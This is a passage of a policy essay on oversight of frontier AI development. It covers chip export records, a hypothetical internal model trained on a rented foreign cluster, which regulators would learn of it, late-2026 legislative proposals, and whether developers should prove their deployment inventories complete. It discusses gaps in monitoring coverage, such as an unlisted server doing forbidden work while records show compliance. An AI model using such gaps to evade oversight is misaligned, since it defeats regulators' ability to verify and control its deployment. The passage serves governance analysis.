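The US government's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site today, so they don't provide a list of clusters. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, data centre operators with advance approval to receive controlled chips, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending these duties to other large buyers would give inspectors a list to start from.

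Congress is considering wider rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged it to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which he said would strengthen controls on chips and chip-making equipment (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips. That would help find chips that had moved, but it wouldn't show what a customer was running on them.

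### An unreleased model on a rented cluster abroad

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model on March 1, 2027, using $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a cluster it rents in a country outside the EU. Only staff in California use the model, to help write software for its successor. The developer has signed the White House Accord and has no plans to release the model.

| Who | What they would learn, and when | What they could check |
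|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally within three months | It receives no list of deployments to check |
| New York's AI office | Nothing, unless some of the development or operation takes place in New York | Nothing |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Probably the same kind of summary as California; an audit report from 2028 | Whether the audit found the framework's promises kept |
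| European Commission | Probably nothing while the model stays internal | It could try to demand information, but its authority would be doubtful |
| US federal government | Nothing that the developer has to report under a general AI law | Nothing routine |
| Auditor under the Accord | Whatever the agreement with the developer provides, with no set date | Whether known controls work |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the machines and the hours, from the first day | Its bills against the developer's list, if it ever saw the list |

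The cloud provider would know about the cluster first and in the most detail, but none of the AI laws in the table requires it to compare its records with the developer's inventory. The public might learn nothing, because a developer has to publish the transparency reports only when it makes a model available to others.

Illinois is the least certain case. It requires a disclosure statement only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but its section on internal-use summaries has no such limit. A developer might still argue that Illinois can't regulate a model with no connection to the state.

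Even the revoked federal duty might have missed this cluster. The developer would have had to report the training run, but the rule on reporting clusters applied to companies that acquired, developed or possessed them. It is unclear whether renting counts as possession, and the rule probably would not have covered the foreign owner.

### Proposals from late 2026

Three of the five principles for a federal law that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would directly affect the monitoring of AI training and deployment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. Independent evaluators would also work inside companies with "employee-like access" to verify safety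 claims (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

Another principle would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Enforcing the rule would depend heavily on a complete inventory, because an enforcer would need to know about every internal deployment of the new model during the wait. An unlisted server that ran for only six hours could do forbidden work while the official records still showed full compliance.

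OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new threshold. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models, InfoCom reports. This differs from coverage, because a model can be easy to monitor without having a monitor connected to it. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

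Neither proposal is close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders support a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Others think his ideas are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a rival bill that would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

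### Should developers have to prove completeness?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a move from transparency to independent verification. Requiring developers to prove that their lists of clusters and deployments are complete would go further. They would have to show regularly how they had searched for unlisted ones and what they couldn't explain.

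The main argument for a duty to search is that only the developer has easy access to most of the necessary records. Under current law, it also faces few of the consequences of not knowing. If it never compares its cloud bills with its inventory, it has no gap to disclose and can make coverage claims in good faith. Under a duty to search, failing to make the comparison would itself be a violation, and a regulator could prove it without first finding a hidden server.

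Developers have serious reasons to keep lists of their clusters and workloads secret, but none that require keeping auditors out. A list of clusters shows how much computing power a company has, and a list of workloads could reveal what it is researching. Cloud contracts may also forbid disclosing a site. Illinois already lets auditors see confidential material on the developer's premises and allows redactions in what the public receives. The regulator could receive the totals and the amount of computing power left unexplained, without project names.

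The lists would also be valuable to thieves, because they would show where a developer keeps its most powerful models and which systems have weak monitoring. California, New York and Illinois exempt internal-use reports from public-records requests, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who broke into the regulator's computers. It would be safer to leave the full list with the developer and give the regulator only the number of entries and a hash of the list. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the list, then test whether it had been complete.

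The cost of a full reconciliation is harder to judge because nobody has published a figure. The records largely exist already, and when Li compared Alibaba's two tables, almost everything matched once the data was complete. Qualified auditors may be the scarcer resource. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US has no accreditation system for auditors of chip exports, whose task is narrower than checking a developer's whole inventory. A law could start with the largest developers, as the state laws do, and with the riskiest workloads.

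Nobody can strictly prove that a list is complete. A law that demanded certainty would either punish honest companies or encourage them to define "deployment" so narrowly that the claim became true. Financial auditors offer "reasonable assurance" instead, and a similar standard could specify which independent records a developer must compare, how often, and how much it may leave unaccounted for. The standard would need separate limits for chip-hours and for deployments, because a small model server uses so few chip-hours that an unlisted one could fit within the chip-hour limit.
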